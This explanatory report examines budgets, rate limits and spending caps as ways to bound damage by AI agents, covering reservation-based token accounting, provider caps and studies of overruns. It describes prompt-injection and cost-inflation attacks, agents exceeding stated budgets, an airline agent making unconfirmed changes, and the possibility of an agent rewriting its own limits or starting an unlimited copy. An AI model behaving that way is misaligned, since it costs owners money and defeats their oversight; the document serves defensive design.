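# Budgets, rate limits and spending caps as limits on the damage an AI agent can do

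## What a numerical limit can guarantee

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Companies and individuals now let agents buy supplies, manage cloud servers, edit code and answer customers. They often limit the possible damage by capping the dollars on a card, the calls per minute or the tokens per task. A token is a fragment of text, usually a few characters long, and most model providers charge by the token. These limits are easy to set and don't require anyone to judge whether a particular action is wise. Some put a firm ceiling on a loss, but others cap a figure that has little to do with the harm an agent can cause.

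### Agents and what they can reach

Anthropic's developer guide *How the agent loop works* describes an agent fixing some failing tests for a user. The model requests a command that runs the tests, and the program around the model executes it and returns three failures. The model then requests two files, edits one and runs the tests again. When they pass, it writes a closing message with no further request, and the loop ends.

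Each of those requests is a tool call. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a tool call as a named operation, such as a transfer of funds, and its parameters, such as the amount and the recipient. The model only produces the request. Other software carries it out, so the request can be checked first. An agent can also give part of its task to other agents, called sub-agents, which make their own tool calls.

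An agent's blast radius is everything it could damage with its access if it errs or someone hijacks it. Hijacking usually means prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page, email or document that the agent reads make it act against its user's wishes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from cyber-security agencies in five countries, gives the example of an agent that installs software patches. Its owner has given it write access across the file system, so a cleverly worded request can also get it to delete the firewall logs. The logs are within the blast radius even though the agent doesn't need to touch them to do its job.

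### Budgets, rate limits, caps and alerts

Every numerical limit applies to a metered quantity, such as tokens, dollars, calls, files or bytes. A budget caps the total an agent may use over a task or a period. A rate limit caps how much it may use per unit of time but doesn't by itself set a total, so an agent restricted to ten deletions a minute can still delete 14,400 files in a day.

The protection a limit gives also depends on what happens when the agent reaches it. A hard cap blocks further actions, while an alert notifies someone and lets the agent continue. A "$100 budget" on a settings page can be either. If it is only an alert, the agent can keep spending past $100 while the owner is asleep.

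### Chance, severity and reach

To see what a limit does to the expected harm, it helps to split that harm into parts. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula from bank regulation. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan as the probability of default, times the share of the money they would lose, times the amount outstanding. The version for agents is:

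expected harm ≈ chance of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The chance that an agent causes harm grows with the length of its run. If every consequential step has the same independent probability *h* of harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. Nagaraj and Lee simulate twelve-step runs, with *h* for financial harm at 0.004 in ordinary operation and 0.18 under attack, for which the formula gives about 5% and 91%. Cutting the run to six steps lowers these to about 2% and 70%. Halving the number of steps therefore roughly halves the risk in ordinary operation, but reduces it by only about a quarter when an attacker has influence over the agent.

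Severity is the size of the damage multiplied by the share that nobody can recover. The recoverable share is the probability that someone detects the harm in time multiplied by the probability that they can then repair it. Blast radius, the third factor, is the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within the agent's scope. Nagaraj and Lee say this number should include dormant permissions, because an attacker will use them.

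| Limit | Main factor | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for steps, calls or tokens | Chance | Shortens the run, so fewer steps can go wrong |
| Ceiling on a single payment | Severity | Keeps any one mistake small |
| Budget for dollars, files or records | Reach | Shrinks the total that the agent can touch |
| Rate limit | Severity | Gives people more time to notice and step in |
| Alert | Severity | Makes detection likelier, and stops nothing |

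None of these limits changes *h*, which depends on the model, the task and the material the agent reads.

The three factors also tend to get worse together. A successful attack makes harmful steps more likely, hides the traces people would need to repair the damage, and opens up access that the agent normally leaves unused. In the simulation, attacks occur in 3% of episodes but account for 98% of the worst 1% of episodes. Multiplying the average factors gives an expected loss of $838 per episode, but the true figure is $1,775. These numbers are illustrative, since Nagaraj and Lee chose the parameters rather than measuring them. Still, they point to an advantage of a hard dollar cap outside the agent's control, which stays the same during an attack, when an estimate of the agent's reliability no longer holds.

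Nagaraj and Lee also prove that detection and repair cannot satisfy a strict limit on irreversible harm, however much is spent on them. The proof relies heavily on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That assumption is reasonable for alerts, because the agent continues after an alert is sent, and the money or data may be gone before anyone reads it.

### Three conditions for a bound

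A limit bounds a loss if the metered quantity tracks the loss, every action that could contribute to the loss is metered, and each action is checked against the limit before it takes effect.

The first condition is that no action can do more than *k* dollars of harm for each unit on the meter. If usage never exceeds a cap of *B* units, the total harm is then at most *k* × *B* dollars. When an agent buys things with prepaid money, *k* is close to 1, because the worst outcome is usually that the owner pays the price and gets nothing. There is no useful *k* for a token budget when the agent can delete a database, because a request to delete the database uses about as many tokens as a request to list its contents.

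Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, demonstrates a spending cap on Anthropic's platform that counts only the cost of the model's tokens. The demonstration agent made eleven tool calls, nearly all of them web searches, for twelve cents. The recorded cost would have been much the same if those calls had been deletions.

The amount a meter records can also differ from the actual loss. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* warns that the company's developer kit estimates costs on the user's machine from a built-in price table, and that the bill may differ. Docker's *Budget*, which documents spending limits for agents, states that a model with no listed price adds nothing to the dollar total, although the program displays a warning.

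Muruaga tries to meter damage more directly. Each resource has a score between 0 and 1 for how much its loss would add to the blast radius, and the system updates the agent's remaining allowance before each action. A separate ceiling limits irreversible effects. This approach is closer to what an owner cares about, but the bound depends on how accurate the scores are, and someone has to decide in advance how much worse it is to lose a customer database than a test server.

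The second condition fails whenever an agent can bypass the limit. A cap on one card does not cover a purchase on a stored account, and a limit on one key does not cover a second key that the agent finds in a file. Keys, tokens and card numbers are credentials, which let whoever holds them act on the account.

Sometimes nothing enforces a configured limit. LiteLLM is a program that relays requests to model providers. According to its *Budgets, Rate Limits* page, if an operator sets a global budget without connecting a database, LiteLLM has no running total to compare with the budget, so it logs one warning at startup and keeps serving requests. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) audited their own work on agent limits and found six declared bounds that nothing enforced. An owner cannot tell from a settings file alone whether any code acts on the number in it.

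The third condition is timing. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, notes that if the accounting fails after an action has reached the outside world, the failure cannot undo the action. Checking the budget beforehand is not quite enough, because two actions can each pass a check against the same remaining $5 and then both spend it. Some systems therefore set aside the most an action could cost before it runs, as *Token Budgets* (2026) proposes for model calls.

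### Overshoot, resets and several agents

Overshoot is the amount by which actual use exceeds a cap. Suppose an agent with a $100 cap runs up to 20 calls in parallel at up to $2 each, and the program adds a call's cost to the total only when the call finishes. When the recorded total is $99.99, it is still under the cap, so 20 calls may be running. All of them will finish, and the final bill can reach $139.99. In general, with a cap *B*, at most *n* calls in parallel and at most *c* dollars per call, spending stays below *B* + *nc*.

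An owner who cannot lose more than $100 should therefore set this cap at $60. The $40 overshoot is the same whatever the cap, so it is 4% of a $1,000 cap and 400% of a $10 one. If a single call has no maximum price, the formula gives no bound. If the meter reports late, the overshoot also includes whatever the agent can spend during the delay.

Real overshoots can be small. In Avilla's demonstration, the cap was $0.10 and the session stopped at $0.12, because the platform checks spending between model requests and lets the request that exceeds the cap finish. Anthropic's developer kit also keeps *n* low where it matters most, because by default it runs tools that change something one at a time. It can run read-only tools in parallel. Several agents working at the same time would raise *n* again.

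A spending cap that resets allows the full amount again in each period. A limit of $100 a day allows $3,000 in 30 days, and it allows $200 within a few minutes if the agent spends one day's allowance just before midnight and the next just after. Some budgets reset on events instead of dates. Docker's resets with every new session, and Anthropic's developer kit resets its budget when the application sends a command to clear the conversation. The kit also does not count a resumed session's earlier spending against the budget. The worst case is then the cap times the number of sessions. If a scheduler or the agent itself can open sessions, the owner also needs a cap on total spending across them.

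Bhardwaj and colleagues found a less obvious way for a limit to reset when a program divides work into steps. When a late step fails, it may send an earlier step back for repair, which restores the earlier step's allowance of attempts. If each step has its own repair budget, two steps can keep repairing each other forever without either budget running out. A single repair budget *R* for the whole job prevents this by limiting the total number of attempts to (*R* + 1) times the sum of the steps' individual allowances. The owner can calculate this maximum before the job starts. For example, a job with five steps, three attempts per step and four repairs overall can take at most 75 attempts.

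Separate caps add up in the same way, so ten agents with a $100 cap each can spend $1,000. Docker's budgets avoid this by making all the agents that use a named budget share it. Otherwise, a run could multiply its allowance by starting more sub-agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives the example of a firm with fifty purchasing agents, each of which may place orders of up to $50,000, and a daily tolerance of $250,000. Five orders of the maximum size use up the tolerance, and one from each agent would total $2.5 million. On most days the agents buy at different times and nothing goes wrong, but a single price alert or injected instruction can make them all buy at once.

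In Muruaga's scheme, budgets can only shrink as authority passes from user to agent to sub-agent, and the amount already used carries forward along the chain. The accompanying theorem covers a single chain. Sub-agents working in parallel could each have the same remaining budget to spend unless they also share a count of what has been used.

The effects of overshoot, daily resets and multiple agents compound. Ten agents with separate $100 daily caps, each able to overshoot by $40 a day, can together spend close to $42,000 in 30 days, even though each agent's settings page would show a cap of $100.

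### Where a limit can sit

Owners can place a limit in the prompt, in the agent's program, in a gateway between the agent and a service, at the service itself, or in several of these places at once. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) recommend nested layers of containment, from a sealed-off process through file and network restrictions to rate limits and budget caps. They note that tighter containment also reduces what the agent can do.

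A limit in the prompt is a sentence such as "spend no more than $50". The model can exceed it by miscounting or ignoring it, and anyone who can put text in front of the model can override it. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a stated budget and a list of priced tools, including a local search at 18 units and a deep-research tool at 260. On questions that a cheap search could answer, an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet exceeded the budget 74% of the time, and one built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 99% of the time.

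Newer models may do better, but more capable models are not reliably more careful with money. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier agents and found a correlation of only about 0.35 between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget. The agents tended to keep spending on tasks they were unlikely to finish. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, told small models their total and remaining budget at every turn and penalised overspending during training, which substantially improved compliance. This makes an agent thriftier, but a hard cap still needs something outside the model that can block spending.

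The agent's program can enforce a limit by counting tokens or dollars as the loop runs and ending the loop at the limit, whatever the model writes next. Anthropic's kit offers such limits on turns and on dollars, and both are off unless the developer sets them. Anyone who can edit the configuration or start a new session could bypass these limits, and that may include the agent. If it can run commands and write files on the machine that holds its settings, it could change the limit for the next run or start a second copy of itself with no limit.

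A gateway moves the check to separate software that the agent's requests must pass through. Amazon Web Services' *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a gateway that tests each request against the owner's rules before allowing or denying access to a tool. According to AWS, the gateway blocks everything by default once the owner attaches a policy, and the rules cover all tool traffic routed through it. However, an agent that holds a credential for a service can bypass the gateway by calling the service directly. The gateway's administrators can also change the rules. A gateway that checks each request separately can refuse one payment of $5,000 but will allow fifty payments of $100, unless it also keeps a running total.

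Muruaga tested this type of enforcement by inserting the attacker's tool call into the agent's run, so the result did not depend on whether the model resisted the attack. On one standard test, data theft fell from 75–100% of cases to zero. The rule that prevented it prohibited certain combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external message. A limit on calls or spending would hardly have helped, because two cheap calls are enough to leak a file.

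When the service itself enforces the limit, the bank, card issuer, cloud company or model provider refuses any action that would exceed it. An agent cannot avoid this check by reaching the same account another way, because every request to the account goes through the service. The account's owner can still raise or remove the limit. In Avilla's demonstration, one request raises the cap from ten cents to five dollars, and another removes it. Anyone with the owner's credential could do the same, including an agent that was given an administrator's key when one with fewer permissions would have been enough. Each service also counts only its own usage, so an agent with accounts at three providers has three separate caps, and the owner's total exposure is their sum.

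## Token budgets inside agent programs

The program that runs an agent can set finer limits than a model provider can. Every model call passes through the program, so it can give a single task or sub-agent its own budget and add up spending across several providers. But many of these programs have had no working budget, or one that counts the wrong thing.

### Sixty-three overruns

In June 2026 Sajjad Khan published *Token Budgets*, which includes a catalogue of cases where agents cost more than their owners intended. On the code-hosting site GitHub, Khan identified 21 popular agent projects that either offered a budget setting or had a fault report about runaway costs. Khan then searched their fault reports for terms such as "infinite loop", "runaway" and "token limit", found 167 candidates and kept 110.

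Khan counts 63 of the 110 as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an actual overrun. In another 28, a project's maintainers acknowledged that a budget feature was missing or broken. The rest are 14 requests for such a feature and 5 borderline cases. A second person labelled the reports without seeing Khan's labels, and the two agreed on 89% of them. However, the labels they used were fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests. Khan grouped the reports separately to get the 63, so the exact figure is less certain than the agreement rate suggests.

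The catalogue also sorts all 110 entries by what drove up the cost. The largest group, with 27 entries, is retry loops, in which a step fails and the agent repeats it with no limit on the total. Another 13 involve growing context. An agent usually resends its history with each model call, so the input cost rises as the history grows. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the history is 100,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the agent has sent about 2.5 million input tokens in total. In one report, a component that only observed the agent sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

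Eleven entries involve delegation, where an agent hands work to sub-agents and their combined spending exceeds what the owner expected. In 12 entries, the framework (ready-made software for building agents) had no usable budget feature. Another 22 concern missing or wrong cost figures, and the remaining 25 involve storage, ignored settings and images. The groups overlap, and the two raters agreed only moderately on how to group the entries, so the counts are approximate.

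The largest documented loss is about $2,150, reported by one user. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) repeats another source's account of two agents that ran up a $47,000 bill by asking each other for clarification for eleven days, but gives no records for it.

Khan's catalogue shows that the same kinds of failure recur in projects with different developers. It doesn't show how often agents overspend, because Khan chose projects partly for their reports of overspending, and nobody knows how many runs went well. As a check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for budget problems, and 12 had at least one qualifying report. Only one person classified the reports in that sample, often from a title and first comment. Both samples leave out commercial products whose fault reports are private.

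Khan found no case in which a fault was fixed before it had cost a user money. This is partly due to the method, since people rarely report faults that haven't cost them anything. The main problem was that the programs lacked a limit that would hold whatever the fault was. Slow repairs mattered less, since several projects fixed the fault within a day or two of the report.

### Reserving the cost of a call

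A program can enforce a spending limit by reserving money before each model call. It calculates the most the call could cost and refuses the call if the balance is smaller than that. Otherwise it subtracts that amount from the balance, makes the call, and adds back the difference between that amount and the actual cost.

Suppose a task has a budget of $1.00, and the model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The agent is about to send a prompt of at most 40,000 tokens and allows an answer of at most 4,000.

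1. The prompt could cost $0.12 and the answer $0.06, so the program reserves $0.18. The balance falls to $0.82.
2. The call actually uses 30,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which cost $0.105.
3. The program returns the unused $0.075, and the balance rises to $0.895.

If every call went like this, the program would allow eight calls and refuse the ninth, because the remaining $0.16 would be less than the $0.18 it has to budget for the call. The ninth call would probably have cost only $0.105.

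If no call costs more than its reservation, and the program never reserves more than the balance, the money spent plus the money on hold cannot exceed the budget. Parallel calls no longer cause overshoot, because the program has already subtracted the most each can cost. The same procedure works for other quantities, such as an action's estimated risk.

The output half of the estimate is easy because the caller can set a maximum answer length. The input half requires a token count. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the common rule of four characters per token can be off by 20–40% for code, structured data or languages other than English, and recommends using the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Khan's cruder but safer default assumes one token per byte of text, and doubles the estimate for Anthropic's models because tool descriptions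 can use more tokens than their length suggests.

Khan's cautious default reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5 times. Counting tokens with the provider's tokenizer brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds to each call. The owner doesn't pay for the excess, but a large reservation blocks other calls while it is in place and leaves part of the budget unusable at the end. In a live test with 40 small tasks and a $0.05 budget, the program completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent $0.0404. The remaining $0.0096 was too little to cover another reservation.

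### Counting steps, checking late and checking early

Khan compared this method with limits that agent developers already use. The test reproduced a retry loop from the catalogue under a cap of $0.0054, with ten runs for each combination of limit and model. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are agent frameworks that can stop a run after a set number of steps. The cost callback is code that adds up the bill after each call, and LiteLLM's proxy does the same from outside the agent's program. The table gives average spending as a share of the cap.

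| Limit | Checks | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, 20 steps | Steps only | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | Steps only | 80% | 1,395% | No completed runs |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | Steps only | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost callback | After the call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM proxy | After the call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Reservation, cruder estimate | Before the call | 70% | 168% | 153% |
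| Reservation, Khan's default | Before the call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

Under the same five-iteration limit, one model cost about 17 times as much as another. In the CrewAI runs that reached 1,395% of the spending cap, the agent finished its task before reaching the step limit. Step counters aren't meant to limit spending, so this isn't a defect, but Khan included them because the catalogue shows people relying on them to control costs.

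The limits that check after each call did much better, but they allowed one extra call, which is a large share of the total when the cap is this small.

Checking before the call helped only when the estimate was high enough. The cruder version underestimated prompts that contained tool descriptions and overspent with two of the three models. Khan's default never exceeded the cap, but the 0% for Claude Haiku came from refusing the first call, so the agent did nothing.

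Larger caps are therefore a fairer test. With a $0.02 cap and Claude Sonnet 4, each of the five existing limits overspent in all 30 of its runs, while the reservation method never overspent. Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so the runs were nearly identical and are much weaker evidence than 30 independent runs would be. A further 160 runs with varying randomness are more convincing, with no overspending and no wrongly refused calls.

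### Two checks against the same money

When several sub-agents share a budget, a program can check the balance before every call and still overspend. Khan demonstrated this with three sub-agents and a shared budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, and the program estimated 31. The program checked the balance before each call but subtracted the cost only afterwards. All three checks happened while the balance was still 60, so the sub-agents all went ahead and spent 69 units in total. This happened in all 30 runs.

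A lock prevents overspending by letting only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve money from it. The first sub-agent then reserves 31 units, leaving 29, and the program refuses the other two. With the lock, none of the 30 runs overspent.

A developer can easily miss this fault, because the unlocked program overspends only when the three calls together use more than the budget. It works correctly with a budget of 100 units, so a test with a generous budget would not reveal the problem.

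Khan's own program is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can forbid copying a value or using it twice. The program treats a budget as such a value, so code that gives the same budget to two sub-agents doesn't compile. In the three-agent test, this prevented overspending, but no better than the lock did. When only one agent used the budget, a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimate also matched the Rust program, with no overspending in 30 runs.

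Rust's compiler saves developers from having to remember the lock, which is useful because 11 catalogue entries involve delegation. But none of the 21 projects uses Rust as its main language, and most use Python, whose compiler doesn't check this. For most developers, the practical lesson is to reserve and subtract in one locked step, and to test with a budget that is too small.

### When a reservation falls short

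The guarantee holds only if every reservation covers the actual cost. Models that reason at length before answering are the most serious threat to this. Providers charge for the reasoning even when they don't show it to the user. According to Khan, this hidden reasoning can use 5 to 50 times as many tokens as the visible answer, and the limit on output length doesn't cover it.

In the earlier example, the program reserved $0.18 for a call that produced 1,000 visible tokens. If the model had also produced 20,000 hidden tokens, the call would have cost $0.405. A program with only $0.18 left would have allowed the call and overspent by $0.225.

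With some providers, the output limit includes reasoning tokens, so the reservation already covers them. With others, the owner has to set the provider's separate limit on reasoning and reserve that amount too. Khan recommends using the provider's control as the main limit for such models. Reserving for the worst case can be very wasteful here, and Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

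Refunds create a different weakness, since the program relies on the provider's report of what a call used. The catalogue lists four faults in one framework, Pydantic AI, involving missing or wrong usage figures. If the user cancels a response halfway, its final count may also never arrive. If the reported usage is too low, the program refunds too many tokens and then spends the difference again.

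Khan simulated this with 1,000 sessions at each level of error. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 sessions overspent, and spending across all sessions averaged 13.9% over the cap. When it reported one fifth, every session overspent, by 138% on average. Comparing the program's total with the provider's actual bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23%. Such large errors may be rare, but the program cannot detect them from its own records.

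A program that never gave refunds would not depend on these reports. In the example with the $1.00 budget, it would allow five calls instead of eight and actually spend about $0.53. An owner who needs a strict guarantee might accept that. The program would still need correct prices and an accurate upper limit on tokens, which can change if the provider raises its rates or alters its tokenizer.

### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

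A program can give each sub-agent its own share of the budget instead of letting them all draw on one balance. The shares must not add up to more than the parent agent's budget. Ye and Tan build this rule into what they call an agent contract, which sets out an agent's task, tools, resource limits, deadline and conditions for success. An agent that delegates work issues smaller contracts from its own budget, and its sub-agents can do the same with theirs.

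Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10–15% of the token budget in reserve and dividing the rest among sub-agents either equally, by expected difficulty, or by negotiation. With 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and three sub-agents, each would get 30,000. If the first finished after using 18,000, its remaining 12,000 would join the reserve, which would grow to 22,000. The program could then give more to a sub-agent that needed it without raising the total budget.

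Splitting a small budget among sub-agents can leave each with too little to run. In Khan's three-agent test, an equal split gave each sub-agent 20 units, but a call required a reservation of 31, so none could start. The shared, locked balance let one of them finish.

Ye and Tan tested their scheme on 50 research topics, with one agent gathering material, another analysing it and a third writing a report. The agents' shares of the token budget never added up to more than the total. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the monitor counted tokens after each action. The overshoot of 16,000 tokens is more than a 15% reserve on a budget of 100,000 would cover.

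Ye and Tan attribute this to a basic limit, which is that a call's token use is known only after the call ends. Reservations largely solve the problem by counting the maximum tokens a call could use instead of the number it actually uses. When Khan set up Ye and Tan's software to check costs before each call, it stayed within a $0.02 cap, as Khan's own program did.

In a second experiment by Ye and Tan, agents writing and reviewing code used 90% fewer tokens under a contract, averaging about 3,500 instead of 34,600. This is weak evidence for token caps, because the cap was 50,000 and most runs probably never came near it. The contract also halved the number of revisions allowed and told the agents their budget, which are likelier explanations for the reduction. The share of problems solved fell from 60% to 53%, a difference that could be due to chance.

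*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that divides budgets in a similar way. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the recipient's allowance from the sender's balance, so the two cannot spend the same tokens. If an agent has a limited budget for a resource, its sub-agents' budgets for that resource must also be limited. Before each model call, the library lowers the maximum answer length to the number of tokens left, but this does not limit the length of the prompt.

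An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent raise its own budget. If an agent with 50,000 tokens handed over −10,000, its balance rose to 60,000. The rule that shares must add up to the total did not prevent this, since 60,000 and −10,000 add up to 50,000, so a program also has to reject any share below zero. The same version kept running after a dollar budget had reached zero. Sikaroudi fixed both faults in the next release.

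### Budgets under deliberate attack

Most of the overruns in Khan's catalogue were accidents. An attacker who controls a web page or tool that an agent uses can also try to run up the bill. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against three such attacks. The first plants long messages that stay in the agent's history, so the owner pays for them again with every call. The second makes a tool return an enormous result. The third returns false timeout errors that prompt the agent to retry.

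The system divides a job into a fixed set of subtasks and gives each a token budget once, based on what harmless runs needed. Restarting or renaming a subtask doesn't renew its budget. All model calls go through a gateway that reserves tokens beforehand and settles the account afterwards. A stuck subtask can draw on a recovery fund, which holds 10% of the total budget and permits three attempts for the whole job. Because nothing refills this fund, an attacker cannot get fresh tokens by causing repeated failures.

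The experiment used 127 simulated tasks, mostly in customer service. Chen and colleagues compared their system with an agent that had the same subtasks but no such budgets. The table shows results with a Qwen model for the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task without budgets | Tokens per task with budgets | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four long messages kept in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
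| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | −3 points |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The defence was most useful against the very large tool result. It saved little against false timeouts, which had not raised costs much. With a DeepSeek model, the results for token use were similar, but the defended agent completed fewer tasks under the strongest version of every attack. When there was no attack, the budgets made little difference to cost or success.

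Much of the remaining performance comes from the recovery fund. Under attack, the Qwen agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the fund and 21% to 31% without it. A hard budget can stop an attacker from running up the bill, but the attacker may still stop the work. An owner who mainly fears large bills may accept that risk, while one who runs an emergency service may not.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the token budgets, because the system also limits the size of tool results and checks for repeated failures, and the undefended agent did neither. A comparison with a plain cap on total tokens would have helped. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the limits and stay just below them.

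The token count does not include the tool calls themselves, so Chen and colleagues limit those separately, to 400 per job. An agent that can issue refunds or delete records could still do a great deal of damage within that limit.

### Telling the model its budget

A simpler approach is to tell the model how much it may spend, but *EcoAgent-Bench* found that models often exceed a stated budget. Ye and Tan cite experiments with TALE, a method that puts a token budget in the prompt. TALE cut token use by 68%, but models often went over when the budget was tight.

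Reminders and training help models stay within a token budget. *BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts special tokens while the model is writing to show how much of the budget is left, and trains the model to respond to them. Lamb and colleagues found that, before training, the larger model they tested stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. Training it only to complete tasks did not fix this. Penalties for overspending helped much more, but no version stayed within budget every time.

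The strictest penalty, which gave the model a negative score for any run over budget even if it completed the task, generally produced the best compliance. But agents trained with it were less successful than those trained with gentler penalties, perhaps because they became too cautious near the limit. If a separate program enforces the cap, an owner doesn't need to rely on the model's restraint and can choose the training that helps agents complete the most tasks.

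Models may overspend partly because they misjudge how much they still need. Lin and colleagues recorded agents at work, then asked the same models at each recorded step to predict how much more of the budget they would need or declare the task impossible. Across all 20 combinations of model and task type, predictions were too low more often than too high. In runs that failed, the models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

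These predictions are still useful. Stopping a run as soon as the model called it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The study measured forecasting, so it doesn't show how often the same models would break a stated limit. But it suggests that an agent's request for a little more money to finish is weak evidence that it will finish.

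Instructions fail in a similar way when the rule isn't about money. Sikaroudi tested an airline service agent that had to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. When simulated customers pushed back without saying yes, the agent, running on GPT-4.1, made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks. Concordat made the tools for changing bookings unavailable until the customer's message contained a yes, and the number fell to zero. This result was guaranteed because the software and the test used the same definition of a yes. The agent still completed about as many tasks as before.

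A model may keep to its budget in a way its owner didn't expect. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, agents could make several calls to outside services in one step. Under a ten-step limit, some of the trained agents made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with about one for an agent trained only to complete tasks. This is efficient, and the prompt encouraged it, but an owner who set a ten-step limit to allow only ten actions would get about nineteen.

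## Spending caps on cloud and model accounts

A spending cap on an account still applies if someone steals the account's key and uses it on another machine, where the limits in the agent's program can't stop them. But providers often learn what an account has spent only after a delay, and some of their budgets and limits send alerts without blocking anything.

### Google Cloud's spend caps

Google Cloud rents out computing and access to Google's Gemini models. Its older budgets email the customer when spending reaches a threshold, but services keep running. In July, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced an alternative that blocks further use once spending reaches a monthly limit.

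Each cap covers one service in one project, Google's unit for grouping a customer's resources. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services: the Gemini API, which programs use to send requests to the models; the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform; and Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions, which run customers' code. A company that uses all four in three projects would need twelve caps.

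The cap relies on a running estimate, because actual costs can take more than a day to appear on billing reports. The estimate uses list prices, so a customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap loses service after spending about $800. According to Nambi, caps on AI services take effect within minutes. The customer pays for anything spent during the delay, so Google Cloud suggests setting the cap slightly below the true limit.

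Customers can also cap spending on Gemini API projects in AI Studio, Google's website for developers. Google's *Billing* puts the delay there at up to about ten minutes and warns that agent sessions and other long tasks can exceed the cap.

When a Google Cloud cap takes effect, requests already in progress still finish, and the customer pays for them. Charges for storage, machines and reserved capacity also continue. Virtual machines aren't among the four services that can be capped, so an agent with permission to rent them could keep adding to the bill after losing access to Gemini.

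Anyone with the right permission on the project or billing account can lift a cap. At launch, the service stayed off until someone lifted the cap. Google now restores it automatically at the start of the next month. This is convenient for a product with customers, but it also lets a forgotten agent spend up to the cap again.

Lifting a cap early removes it for the rest of the month unless someone also raises the amount. A team that lifts its cap on the tenth to finish an urgent job could have no cap for almost three weeks. Moving a project to another billing account also deletes its caps and restores any service they had blocked.

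### What other providers offer

Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS now have monthly caps that block use as well. The table draws on Anthropic's *Rate limits*, OpenAI's *Spend limits* and AWS documentation for a feature that only some customers can use so far.

| Provider | What a customer can cap | At the cap | When service returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | One service in one project | New requests fail | Next month, or when someone lifts the cap |
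| Anthropic | The organisation, or a workspace within it | New requests fail | Next month, or when someone raises or removes the limit |
| OpenAI | The organisation, or a project within it | New requests fail, if the customer has turned on enforcement | Next month, or when someone raises or removes the limit |
| AWS | A project | Everything in the project stops | When the project's owner raises the limit |

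These caps apply to projects, workspaces or whole organisations, not to individual keys. An owner who wants to cap one agent's spending can give it its own project or workspace, with one key.

OpenAI's project limits have changed. Willison (2024) welcomed a new project cap that, according to its label, would make OpenAI reject requests above it. Later, a user reported in the forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that the limits only sent notifications. A limit now only sends alerts unless the customer turns on a separate setting that enforces it, so an owner who set one years ago should check whether it is enforced.

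A spending limit on Anthropic's default workspace may not count or stop sessions on the company's hosted agent service, or some use of Claude Code. The organisation's limit covers all of this, so an owner can rely on it to cap worst-case spending.

The AWS limit stops machines and databases as well as model calls, so it covers much more than Google's, but it can also delete data and models. If the owner does nothing for 90 days after reaching the limit, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. An optional control shuts down the most expensive resources about four days before the project would reach its limit. This can delete a customised model, which the customer would then have to train again.

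Anthropic and Google also impose their own caps, which rise as an account builds up a history. Anthropic's standard tiers have monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. Google's are $250, $2,000 and at least $20,000. A Google customer qualifies for the top tier after paying a total of $1,000, provided at least 30 days have passed since the first payment. A company that spends $180 a month would qualify in six months, and its automatic cap would then be more than 100 times its monthly bill.

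### Stolen keys and late bills

A startup of three developers in Mexico usually spent about $180 a month. *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, by Maruccia, reports that in February 2026 someone used the startup's stolen Google key to run up the larger bill in two days. Techzine puts the exact figure at $82,314. Both reports rely on a Reddit post by one of the developers. Whatever limits the account had, they did not stop the charges from exceeding 450 times the usual monthly amount.

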